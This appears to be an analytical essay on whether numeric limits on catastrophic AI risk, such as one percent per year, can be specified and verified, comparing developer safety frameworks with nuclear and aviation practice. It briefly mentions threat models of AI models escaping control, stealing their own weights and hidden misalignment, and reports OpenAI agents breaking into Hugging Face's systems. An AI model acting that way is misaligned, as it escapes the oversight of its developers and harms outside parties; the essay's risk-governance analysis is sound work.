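# Numeric Limits on Catastrophic AI Risk: Whether They Can Be Verified and Can Bind a Developer

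## Risk thresholds and how AI developers state them today

A numeric risk threshold is a limit on how probable a catastrophe from an AI developer's work may be, for example no more than one percent per year. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies for managing such risks, which most people in the field call safety frameworks. In its framework, a company describes the dangers it takes seriously (such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control), how it will test for them, and what it will do if the results are bad. The frameworks contain many numbers, but the leading developers mostly describe how much risk of a catastrophe they will accept in words such as "acceptable", "reliably low" and "sufficiently minimize".

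### Risk, tolerance and threshold

Risk has two parts, the probability of a harm and its severity. Multiplying them gives the expected harm, which helps in comparing options but hides something: a one percent chance of 10,000 deaths and the certain death of 100 people both come to 100 expected deaths. A risk threshold keeps the two parts separate. Whoever sets it picks a severity $s$ and a period $T$, and caps the probability at $p$:

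$$P(\text{at least one event of severity } s \text{ or worse during } T) \le p$$

If $s$ is 1,000 deaths, $T$ is one year and $p$ is 0.01, the limit caps the chance of a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people at 1% per year. Raising $s$ to a million deaths without changing $p$ loosens the limit, because it no longer covers disasters that kill fewer than a million.

A risk tolerance is broader than a risk threshold. It is the amount of risk that someone has decided to accept, however they express it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expressed one in words in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), where it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This isn't a risk threshold, because nobody can compare an estimate with it.

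Most of the limits that developers test against are capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger added safeguards or a halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry once it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI can check this by testing the model. The probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many people would try to create such threats, how many would succeed and how many others would die.

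A compute threshold is even less directly tied to harm. It is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can work out the figure before the model exists. But two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ considerably in what they can do, and even more in how people will use them.

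### Why the frameworks settled on capabilities

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first policy, version 1.0 of Anthropic's, appeared that September. OpenAI followed on December 18 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds.

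These thresholds implied from the start that some risk was tolerable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's first policy paired levels of capability with the safeguards it would need to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". Anthropic could then apply these pairings without putting a number on the acceptable level.

Part of the reason was practical. A developer can score a model's answers to a set of virology tasks, but no test measures the probability that someone will use the model in an attack. OpenAI tracks a category of risk in full only if it can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that closely follow the potential for severe harm. According to METR's extracts from its framework, Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable routes by which a model could cause a harm and sets the threshold at the smallest set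 of abilities those routes require. Microsoft says it keeps its thresholds qualitative to stay flexible while the understanding of these risks is at an early stage.

Developers also had less need for a precise risk tolerance while models were weak. If a model can't help with a weapon at all, its developer can be confident that it adds almost nothing to the risk without estimating the number of attackers or the strength of the safeguards. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' own limitations had so far given it this kind of confidence. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, someone has to judge whether the safeguards have reduced the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) far enough, and the frameworks describe "far enough" only in words.

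On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Critical is the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's framework. For cybersecurity, it includes a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

Lawmakers have also relied on capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers defined by model capabilities. Developers may add risk estimates to these tiers, including probabilities, but the Code's wording doesn't require them to.

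Capability thresholds can be numeric, which makes them easy to mistake for limits on risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, which Anthropic will treat as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each increase threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two years' worth of progress, or a gain of $9 \times 9 = 81$ times. OpenAI's comparable threshold, for its Critical level, is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Both thresholds set demanding and fairly exact conditions on the pace of research, but neither gives a probability of harm.

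Two episodes from November 2026 show how loosely capability thresholds can track risk. On November 10 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model), dated the previous day, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since one judgment concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. In the second episode, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models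 had already crossed the early warning threshold. A developer can cross a capability threshold while risk is low, and could presumably stay below one while risk is high if the danger came by a route that nobody had thought to test.

### The wording now in use

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Its stated aim for the whole industry is to "keep catastrophic risks reliably low", and its recurring standard is that a developer should make a "strong argument". For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". That phrase compares the probability of harm with and without the model, but it gives neither the starting probability nor the size of increase that would count as significant,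 and the policy doesn't state a probability of harm anywhere else.

The meaning of "catastrophic" is also loose. Anthropic declines to adopt a statutory definition and uses what it calls the word's plain meaning, which covers harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. Its tolerance for risk varies with circumstances too. Anthropic commits to explaining in each periodic risk report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so it might accept a level of risk from a very useful model that it would reject from one of little use. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, the company has treated its most ambitious safeguards as recommendations to the industry that it can't commit to following alone. This change also affected its pledges to pause.

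Under version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capabilities until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. For Critical capabilities, the same condition applies during development. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It therefore specifies the severity part of a risk threshold, but not how low the probability of such harm must be for the risk to count as sufficiently minimized.

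AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" and objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds both necessary and sufficient at any level of dangerous capability. This is a fair objection to the wording. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists concrete safeguards and security controls, some of which an outsider could check, but a list of safeguards can't determine how much remaining risk is too much.

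OpenAI has kept this vocabulary while revising its safety rules in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for legal compliance and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by August 18 it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use). At each stage of a model's life, the combined protections must be "sufficient for the model’s capabilities and access".

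Google DeepMind comes closest to using the language of risk management. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an assessment process that ends in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", so someone at least has to record a decision. The company still defines its thresholds by capability, and in April 2026 it added another kind, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. METR reproduces the version 3.0 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so applying this threshold strictly would require estimating both, but the definition gives no figure for either.

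xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is the odd one out, because it does advertise numbers. Its framework sets out, in the words that METR quotes, "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize" to manage the safety of its models. METR remarks that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, lean on quantitative benchmarks far more than most of their peers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a score, and a benchmark score is a different quantity from a probability of catastrophe, even when both come as percentages.

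Suppose a developer will release a model only if it answers fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests in some test. A user who tries twenty differently worded requests, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success, gets at least one answer with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and a determined attacker would do better by learning from each refusal. But the answer might be useless, or the user might lack a laboratory or mean no harm. The risk of a catastrophe could therefore be far above or far below 5 percent, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Still, an outsider with the same test and model can reproduce the score, an advantage that none of the verbal standards above has.

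### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

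Risk tolerance was among the companies' weakest areas. Stelling and colleagues define it as the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as probability and severity, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining one. They found that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, "quantitative or qualitative". A company could therefore have earned some credit by describing in words an observable situation it would not accept, so the low scores were not simply a penalty for leaving out numbers.

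Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework needs an explicit risk tolerance because its other parts depend on one. In the scheme they grade against, a company picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of weapons knowledge, and sets a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet if that sign reaches a certain level. The company must then use a risk model to show that meeting the standard keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance. Without a stated tolerance, the company has nothing to calibrate the danger level and the safeguard standard to. It still accepts some level of risk, they argue, but only implicitly through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily examine it. A stated tolerance would also show when a company later relaxed its standards.

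The scores measure how closely policies match SaferAI's own idea of good practice, which includes a probabilistic risk tolerance. The grading scheme comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the grading. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment, that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that a company may not do what it commits to in writing. They also say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34 percent applies to an older policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The finding on risk tolerance seems more reliable than the overall ranking, because anyone can check the policies for the missing probability. Anthropic's current policy doesn't give one either.

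### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in the system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, and "low" in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September.

Because the scale is ordered, readers can see that Anthropic moved up one step within about two months. If the company had reported only that its risks were acceptable, it could have used the same word both times, and readers would not have seen the change.

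A reader can't tell from the two labels how much Anthropic's estimate of the risk rose. A move from one chance in 100,000 to one in 10,000 would fit them, and so would a move from 0.5 percent to 0.6 percent. The labels don't show whether the danger itself grew, which would call for stronger safeguards, or whether Anthropic became less sure of its earlier judgment, which would call for better tests. A reader also couldn't check whether either model met a limit of one percent per year, because the labels have no stated period. And "low" may not mean the same thing for a harm that kills a thousand people as for one that kills a billion.

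The problem gets worse when an argument combines several of these words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases part of its case on the claim that severe and pervasive misalignment (a model broadly pursuing harmful aims of its own) is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It supports this claim with four lines of evidence, each of which leads to a weaker conclusion on its own, "unlikely" for two and "somewhat unlikely" for the other two. Four modest reasons can make a strong case together if they are largely independent, but a much weaker one if they share a blind spot, and readers cannot calculate the combined likelihood from adjectives. The report also claims that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

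Whether the risk Anthropic describes falls under a one percent limit depends on what numbers its words stand for. The numbers here are illustrative, not Anthropic's. If "very unlikely" means 2 percent, "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, and a misaligned model would always attempt something catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe by this route is $0.02 \times (1 - 0.6)$, or 0.8 percent, just under the limit. If "very unlikely" means 5 percent, which is also an ordinary reading of the phrase, the chance is 2 percent, twice the limit. METR's agreement that the risk from the July models was low has the same problem, since two parties can both call a risk low while having in mind numbers on opposite sides of the limit.

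## What a one-percent-per-year limit has to specify

Suppose a developer promises that "the risk of catastrophe stays below one percent per year". Unlike a promise of "low" risk, this one gives a number and a period, but two honest analysts with the same evidence could still disagree about whether the developer was keeping it. One might count any disaster that kills a thousand people, while the other might count only disasters that threaten humanity. They might also disagree about which models the promise covers, or about how dangerous the world would be without the developer.

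### Which harm

A risk threshold has the general form $P(\text{harm of at least } S \text{ within time } T) \le p$. The promise specifies $p$ (0.01) and $T$ (one year) but not the severity $S$, and published notions of a catastrophe differ enormously. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that Anthropic's 2023 policy gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023) uses the death of more than 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people.

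Anthropic's definition also required that an AI model directly cause the harm and that the harm would not have occurred without the model. If a group uses a chatbot for one of the twenty steps in making a pathogen, analysts could disagree about whether the chatbot directly caused the resulting harm.

A single value of $S$ also makes no distinction between a disaster that kills a thousand people and one that kills a billion. Some hazardous industries use an F-N curve, which gives the highest tolerable frequency $F$ of events that kill at least $N$ people, for each value of $N$. Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggest that AI limits should fall in proportion as the death toll rises. A limit of 1 percent per year for 1,000 deaths would then become 0.1 percent for 10,000 deaths, 0.001 percent for a million, and about one in 800 million per year for the death of all 8 billion people.

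An alternative is to limit expected harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period and gives each component of an AI system a share of a "risk budget". Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, likewise want developers eventually to express their risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. But a budget for expected harm adds up outcomes of every size, so a developer could offset a larger chance of a huge disaster by preventing many small accidents. An F-N curve prevents this because it has a separate ceiling for each size of disaster.

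### Ten years and five developers

A limit of one percent per year allows a fresh one percent every year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{10} \approx 0.096$$

or about 9.6 percent. Over a century it is about 63 percent.

The limit also has to specify which year a harm belongs to. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't recall them, so a release this year could lead to a disaster five years later. An analyst could count all the harm that this year's decisions will ever cause, or the harm that occurs this year because of any past decision. The second method would leave most of the danger out of the developer's assessment before the release.

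The limit also has to specify whose activity it covers. If it applies to each model separately, a developer that runs six models with independent risks of 1 percent each has a combined risk of about 5.9 percent per year. If it applies to each developer, the total risk depends on how many developers there are. Five developers with independent risks of 1 percent each have a combined risk of $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9 percent, per year and $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39.5 percent, over ten years.

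Developers' risks are probably correlated. They use similar training methods, so a flaw that lets one company's model escape control may well exist in the others' models. The table shows how the totals change under different assumptions, with each developer's risk set at 1 percent in the first year.

| How the five developers' risks are related | First year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.9% | 39.5% |
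| About half of each developer's risk comes from one shared cause | 3.0% | 26.1% |
| All of it comes from one shared cause | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous: a 1 in 10 chance that each developer's risk is 10% every year, otherwise zero | 4.1% | 9.9% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because much of the uncertainty about AI concerns facts that are the same for every company and don't change from year to year. In that case, the ten-year total can hardly rise above 10 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that the technology would never cause a catastrophe. But if the technology is dangerous, a catastrophe within the decade is almost certain.

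Correlation between developers' risks lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe but not the expected number. With five developers at 1 percent each, the expected number in the first year is 0.05 in every row of the table, so correlation makes it more likely that several catastrophes happen together.

People are exposed to the combined risk from all developers. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, point out that society accepts risk from all the companies collectively, while most discussion concerns the procedures of individual ones. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues also define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept. If five independent developers had equal limits, each would need a limit of about 0.2 percent per year to keep their joint risk to 1 percent per year, or about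 0.02 percent per year to keep it to 1 percent over ten years. Somebody would have to divide up the total, and when a sixth developer arrived, either the existing shares would shrink or the total would grow.

### Before or after safeguards

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk managers in most mature safety-critical industries distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains with safeguards in place. Suppose a model without safeguards would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe per year, and the safeguards prevent 95 percent of it. The residual risk is 0.5 percent per year, so the developer would meet a 1 percent limit if it applied to residual risk but exceed it by a factor of ten if it applied to inherent risk.

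Residual risk is what the public actually faces, so a ceiling should apply to it. The estimate has to include the chance that the safeguards fail altogether. If there is a 6 percent chance each year that someone steals the model and strips out its protections (assume for simplicity that this happens at the start of the year), the risk becomes

$$0.94 \times 0.5\% + 0.06 \times 10\% = 1.07\%$$

and the developer is over the limit. Inherent risk is more useful as a trigger, because it shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent.

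### Total or added risk

The chance of some disasters was substantial before modern AI. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that put the annual risk of a bioweapons disaster without AI, killing more than 1,000 people, above 1 percent. If the limit covered every such disaster whatever its cause, the world would have broken it before anyone trained a model. For harms like this, a limit on marginal risk makes more sense:

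$$P(H \mid \text{the developer's activity}) - P(H \mid \text{baseline}) \le p$$

Here $H$ is a harm of at least $S$ within time $T$, and the baseline is the situation without the activity. If the annual probability of a biological catastrophe is 1 percent at baseline and 1.5 percent with the model, the marginal risk is half a percentage point.

One could also call this a 50 percent increase, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends absolute terms, because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. Anderson-Samways and colleagues make a similar objection to a tentative threshold in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which would have applied once AI became the primary source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. They read this as the point where AI risk equals the risk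 from everything else. On that reading, if other biological risk rose to 10 percent per year, AI risk could also reach 10 percent before the threshold applied.

Developers like marginal risk partly because it is easier to measure. A trial can compare how far novices get with a model and without one. This advantage mostly disappears when the limit is set in percentage points. If a trial suggests that a model makes attacks 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the analyst still needs the baseline probability to calculate how many percentage points the model adds.

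There is also a choice of baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 uses an earlier date, so its baseline is fixed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a baseline that changes with every release. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes heightened marginal risk as arising when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

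Suppose the risk was 1 percent per year before AI and each new model adds half a percentage point. Every model meets a marginal limit of one point when compared with its predecessor, but after six releases the total risk is 4 percent per year. The third release would have broken the limit if models were compared with a fixed baseline from before AI. Alaga and Chen (2025) warn about this kind of drift in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, and their review found that developers' policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

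A baseline that includes competitors' models is particularly problematic because it can hide risk that developers create together. Suppose a biological catastrophe has a 1 percent annual probability without AI and a 4 percent probability if at least one of five equally capable models is available. Removing any one model leaves the probability at 4 percent, because an attacker can use another. Each developer can therefore truthfully report zero marginal risk, even though the five models together add three percentage points to the annual probability.

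Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly. Google DeepMind was one of them, and Stelling and colleagues gave its risk tolerance a lower score for letting such comparisons justify deployment. The argument for the practice is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, which is probably right for some kinds of misuse. But Williams and colleagues point out that total risk can still rise, because accidents become more common as more people use poorly protected models, and because an attacker may combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither makes possible alone. According to Koessler and colleagues, if developers also counted the models they expect competitors to release, each company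 might behave recklessly partly because it assumed that the others would.

Other industries also make comparisons, but with a different effect. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

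*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, then what the models add. It notes that loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system itself acts against its developer's wishes, have no baseline of the usual kind. Without the AI system there is nothing to lose control of, so the marginal risk is the total risk. One limit could therefore cover both loss of control and harms that can also occur without AI, if it counted only the risk AI adds and fixed the baseline at a date before modern AI.

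### Best estimate or upper bound

Nobody knows the annual risk exactly, so the limit has to specify which estimate must stay below one percent, such as the median, the mean or a 95 percent upper bound. Suppose an analyst thinks the risk is equally likely to be above or below 0.5 percent, which is her median, and has a 5 percent chance of exceeding 5 percent, which is her upper bound. If her uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), her mean is about 1.3 percent. The developer then meets the limit on the median, narrowly exceeds it on the mean and exceeds it by a factor of five on the upper bound.

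All three figures come from the same beliefs. If the limit concerns the overall probability of a catastrophe, the mean is the right one, because it weights each possible level of risk by how likely that level is. The median doesn't reflect how high the risk is in the bad cases. "Best estimate" could refer to either the mean or the median.

An upper bound is more cautious than a median and counts uncertainty against the developer. If better evidence reduced the analyst's 95 percent bound from 5 percent to 0.9 percent while her median stayed at 0.5 percent, the developer would go from failing to passing without any change to the model. This gives developers a reason to gather evidence, but a safe model could fail because nobody had studied it enough. A limit that uses an upper bound also needs to specify a confidence level, since a 99 percent bound is higher than a 95 percent one.

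### Limits in other fields

One percent per year looks lax beside the numbers from nuclear power and aviation, though these cover different events and different amounts of activity.

| Activity | Figure | Event | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 | Damage to the reactor core | Reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | "Unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000, "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million | Death | Plant-year |
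| US aviation | 1 in a billion | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | Flight-hour |
| NASA crewed spaceflight | 1 in 270 | Death of the crew | Mission |
| AI, running example | 1 in 100 | Catastrophe, severity unstated | Year |

Campos quotes the US reactor figure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ziosi and colleagues take the UK nuclear and US aviation figures from Koessler and colleagues. The spaceflight figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025).

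A country with 100 reactors that each just met the 1 in 10,000 figure would have about a 1 percent chance of core damage somewhere each year, the same as the AI limit. However, core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of a core melted, but the containment building held. Reactors also do better than the figure requires. According to the source Campos quotes, the best operating plants are at about 1 in a million.

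The risk allowed under the aviation limit also adds up across the industry. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year and every aircraft were exactly at the limit of one in a billion per hour, the chance of such a failure somewhere would be about 5 percent each year. But an airliner carries a few hundred people, which limits the possible harm in a way that may not apply to AI.

Aviation risk can be measured per flight-hour, but AI has no obvious equivalent unit. A developer could measure risk per conversation or per hour of an AI agent's work, but a conversation about virology may carry far more risk than one about cooking. An annual limit avoids the need for such a unit, but if use grows tenfold, the average risk per use has to fall to a tenth of what it was to stay within the same limit.

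The UK figures look like limits on individual risk, the chance that one exposed person dies. We can convert the AI limit to the same terms by assuming that everyone on Earth is equally exposed. If a disaster that kills 1 percent of humanity has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, each person's annual chance of dying from it is $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 1 in 10,000. That is the UK's "unacceptable" line. If the disaster kills 1,000 people, each person's chance is about 1 in 800 million, far below the "broadly acceptable" line. If it kills everyone, the chance is 1 in 100. The same one percent limit can therefore look very strict or intolerable depending on how severe the disaster is, which the promise doesn't specify.

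A large disaster can also look harmless when measured as individual risk, because the measure averages the harm over a large population. This is one reason regulators set separate limits on societal risk, the risk of single events that kill many people.

Consent also matters. MIRI notes that about 1 percent of crewed launches fail, and that everyone involved knows the danger and thinks the work is worth it. A developer at the AI limit would impose roughly the risk of one such launch each year, but on people who haven't volunteered and mostly can't opt out.

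Even with matching units, the estimates would rest on different evidence. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute discussed risk thresholds with nuclear and aviation representatives at the AI Action Summit. The OECD's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, records the objection that AI systems keep changing, have many uses and offer little data on past incidents. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds. That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't make a first estimate for AI as reliable as a modern one for a reactor.

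### Levels proposed for AI

The proposal by Anderson-Samways and colleagues has the most explicit basis. It starts from a survey of societal-risk limits across industries and countries, published by Flamberg and others in 2016. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, the highest tolerable frequency ranged from 1 in 10,000 per year (0.01 percent) to 1 in 10 billion per year (0.00000001 percent). One percent per year is a hundred times the loosest of these limits and a hundred million times the strictest.

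Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the loosest limit in the range, 1 in 10,000, in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter, though the International Maritime Organization still uses the original for some purposes. The strictest, 1 in 10 billion, is a Czech standard for hazardous facilities. It allows an average of one event every 10 billion years, more than twice the age of the Earth, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues concede that many such facilities may be unable to meet it.

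They tentatively suggest that developers set the threshold for ASL-4 somewhere in this range, and the threshold for ASL-3, the level below, a hundred times lower. ASL-4 was then the highest safety level for which Anthropic had sketched any thresholds. Both thresholds would apply to risk before safeguards, so crossing one would trigger stronger protection. The risk would be the number of percentage points AI adds to a baseline.

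The argument for these numbers is that society shouldn't tolerate more risk from AI than it does from other industries. This is a reasonable starting point, but the survey was not exhaustive, and the top of the range is a million times the bottom, which leaves most of the decision open. The comparison is also inexact, because other industries generally limit the risk that remains with their safety systems working. A limit on risk before safeguards is therefore considerably stricter than the same number would be in those industries.

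Campos gives two examples of a limit that states a likelihood and a severity. One is a "1% chance of >1% deaths" and the other is a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humans. Since they are illustrations, he doesn't derive them or give a period for either. If both were annual limits, each person's average risk of death would be 1 in 10,000 a year under the first and 1 in 100,000 under the second. Campos also writes that "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name for responsible scaling if developers can't rule out a 1 percent risk of extinction, but he again gives no period.

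Caputo and colleagues also use numbers to illustrate a method. In their example, regulators or companies might accept a 1 percent chance of serious harm and reject a 5 percent chance, but the memo doesn't define "serious" in numbers or specify a time period. They would base the actual cutoffs on society's tolerance for risk, which could be estimated by surveying the people affected or studying the risks they already accept. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues want developers to consult the public and seek guidance from regulators when they set a tolerance. None of these works derives a limit of one percent per year.

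## Arguments for and against stating the limit as a number

To adopt a one percent limit, a developer would have to choose a severity, a baseline and a kind of estimate, and then produce an estimate that nobody yet knows how to make well. Promising in words to keep the risk low takes far less work, so the case for a number depends on what the extra work achieves.

### What a number adds

Campos objects mainly that verbal standards leave developers too much room. A promise constrains a developer only if some finding would count as breaking it, and people who read "unlikely" differently will disagree about which findings do. His example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which described an ASL-3 model as unlikely to overcome even simple security measures against stealing its own weights, and unlikely to survive in the outside world. "Unlikely" might mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. A lasting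 escape requires both steps, so if the two are independent, its chance is 1 in 100 on the loosest reading and 1 in a million on the strictest.

Readers differ widely over what words for probability mean. In 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those officials, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), his account of the episode, reports answers from 20 to 80 percent. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin (2018) found a similar spread when about 1,700 people put percentages on common phrases in an online survey. Most readings of "real possibility" fell between about 20 and 80 percent.

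David Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. The panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10 percent and "very likely" for those above 90 percent. Readers interpreted the panel's terms as closer to 50 percent than it intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the sentences also gave the numerical range. Studies of this kind mostly concern everyday probabilities. A limit on catastrophe has to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, and English has even fewer settled words for that.

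A developer could define its words with numeric ranges, as the climate panel does, but then it would have a numeric limit. A better reply to Campos is that it is also hard to hold a developer to a numeric promise. If the limit is 1 percent per year and a developer's true risk is 5 percent, it still has about a 60 percent chance ($0.95^{10}$) of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe does happen, a developer that claimed to be under the limit can say it was unlucky. Outsiders therefore can't judge the promise by its outcome. They can still ask whether the developer's estimate is below the limit and whether its inputs are sound, whereas "unlikely" gives them no fixed level to compare an estimate with.

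A numeric limit also separates the factual question of how probable a catastrophe is from the value question of how much risk society should accept. Virologists and security engineers may know more than other people about the first question, but this gives them no special authority over the second. A developer that calls a risk "acceptable" answers both at once, and a critic can't tell whether to dispute the evidence or the values. With a numeric limit, a legislature could choose the ceiling while specialists estimated whether a developer was under it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung add in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company that decides in advance how much risk is acceptable will find it harder to convince itself to accept more once it has a model to sell.

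In practice, estimating the risk can't be fully separated from choosing the limit. An analyst who decides how much to add to the estimate for unforeseen dangers is partly deciding how cautious to be. The limit is also hard to choose because people disagree about the value of future generations and about how much caution thin evidence calls for. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already decide these matters implicitly when they release a model, which is a reason to begin the public debate early.

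A numeric limit also puts different dangers on one scale. Suppose a developer sets its capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately, and unknowingly allows a 0.9 percent annual risk of a cyber catastrophe and a 0.05 percent annual risk of an equally severe biological one. Extra work on cyber safeguards would probably prevent more harm than extra work on biological ones, but the thresholds don't show this. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would be enough for the comparison, but they think a limit helps ensure that somebody acts on the estimates. The comparison also requires reasonably accurate estimates. If the cyber figure could be too high by a factor of 30, the biological risk might be the larger one.

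A limit on risk is attractive to a regulator because it doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard. Companies can look for cheaper or better ones, and the rule won't become outdated when they find them. But the regulator has to examine each company's estimate individually, and may have to produce its own.

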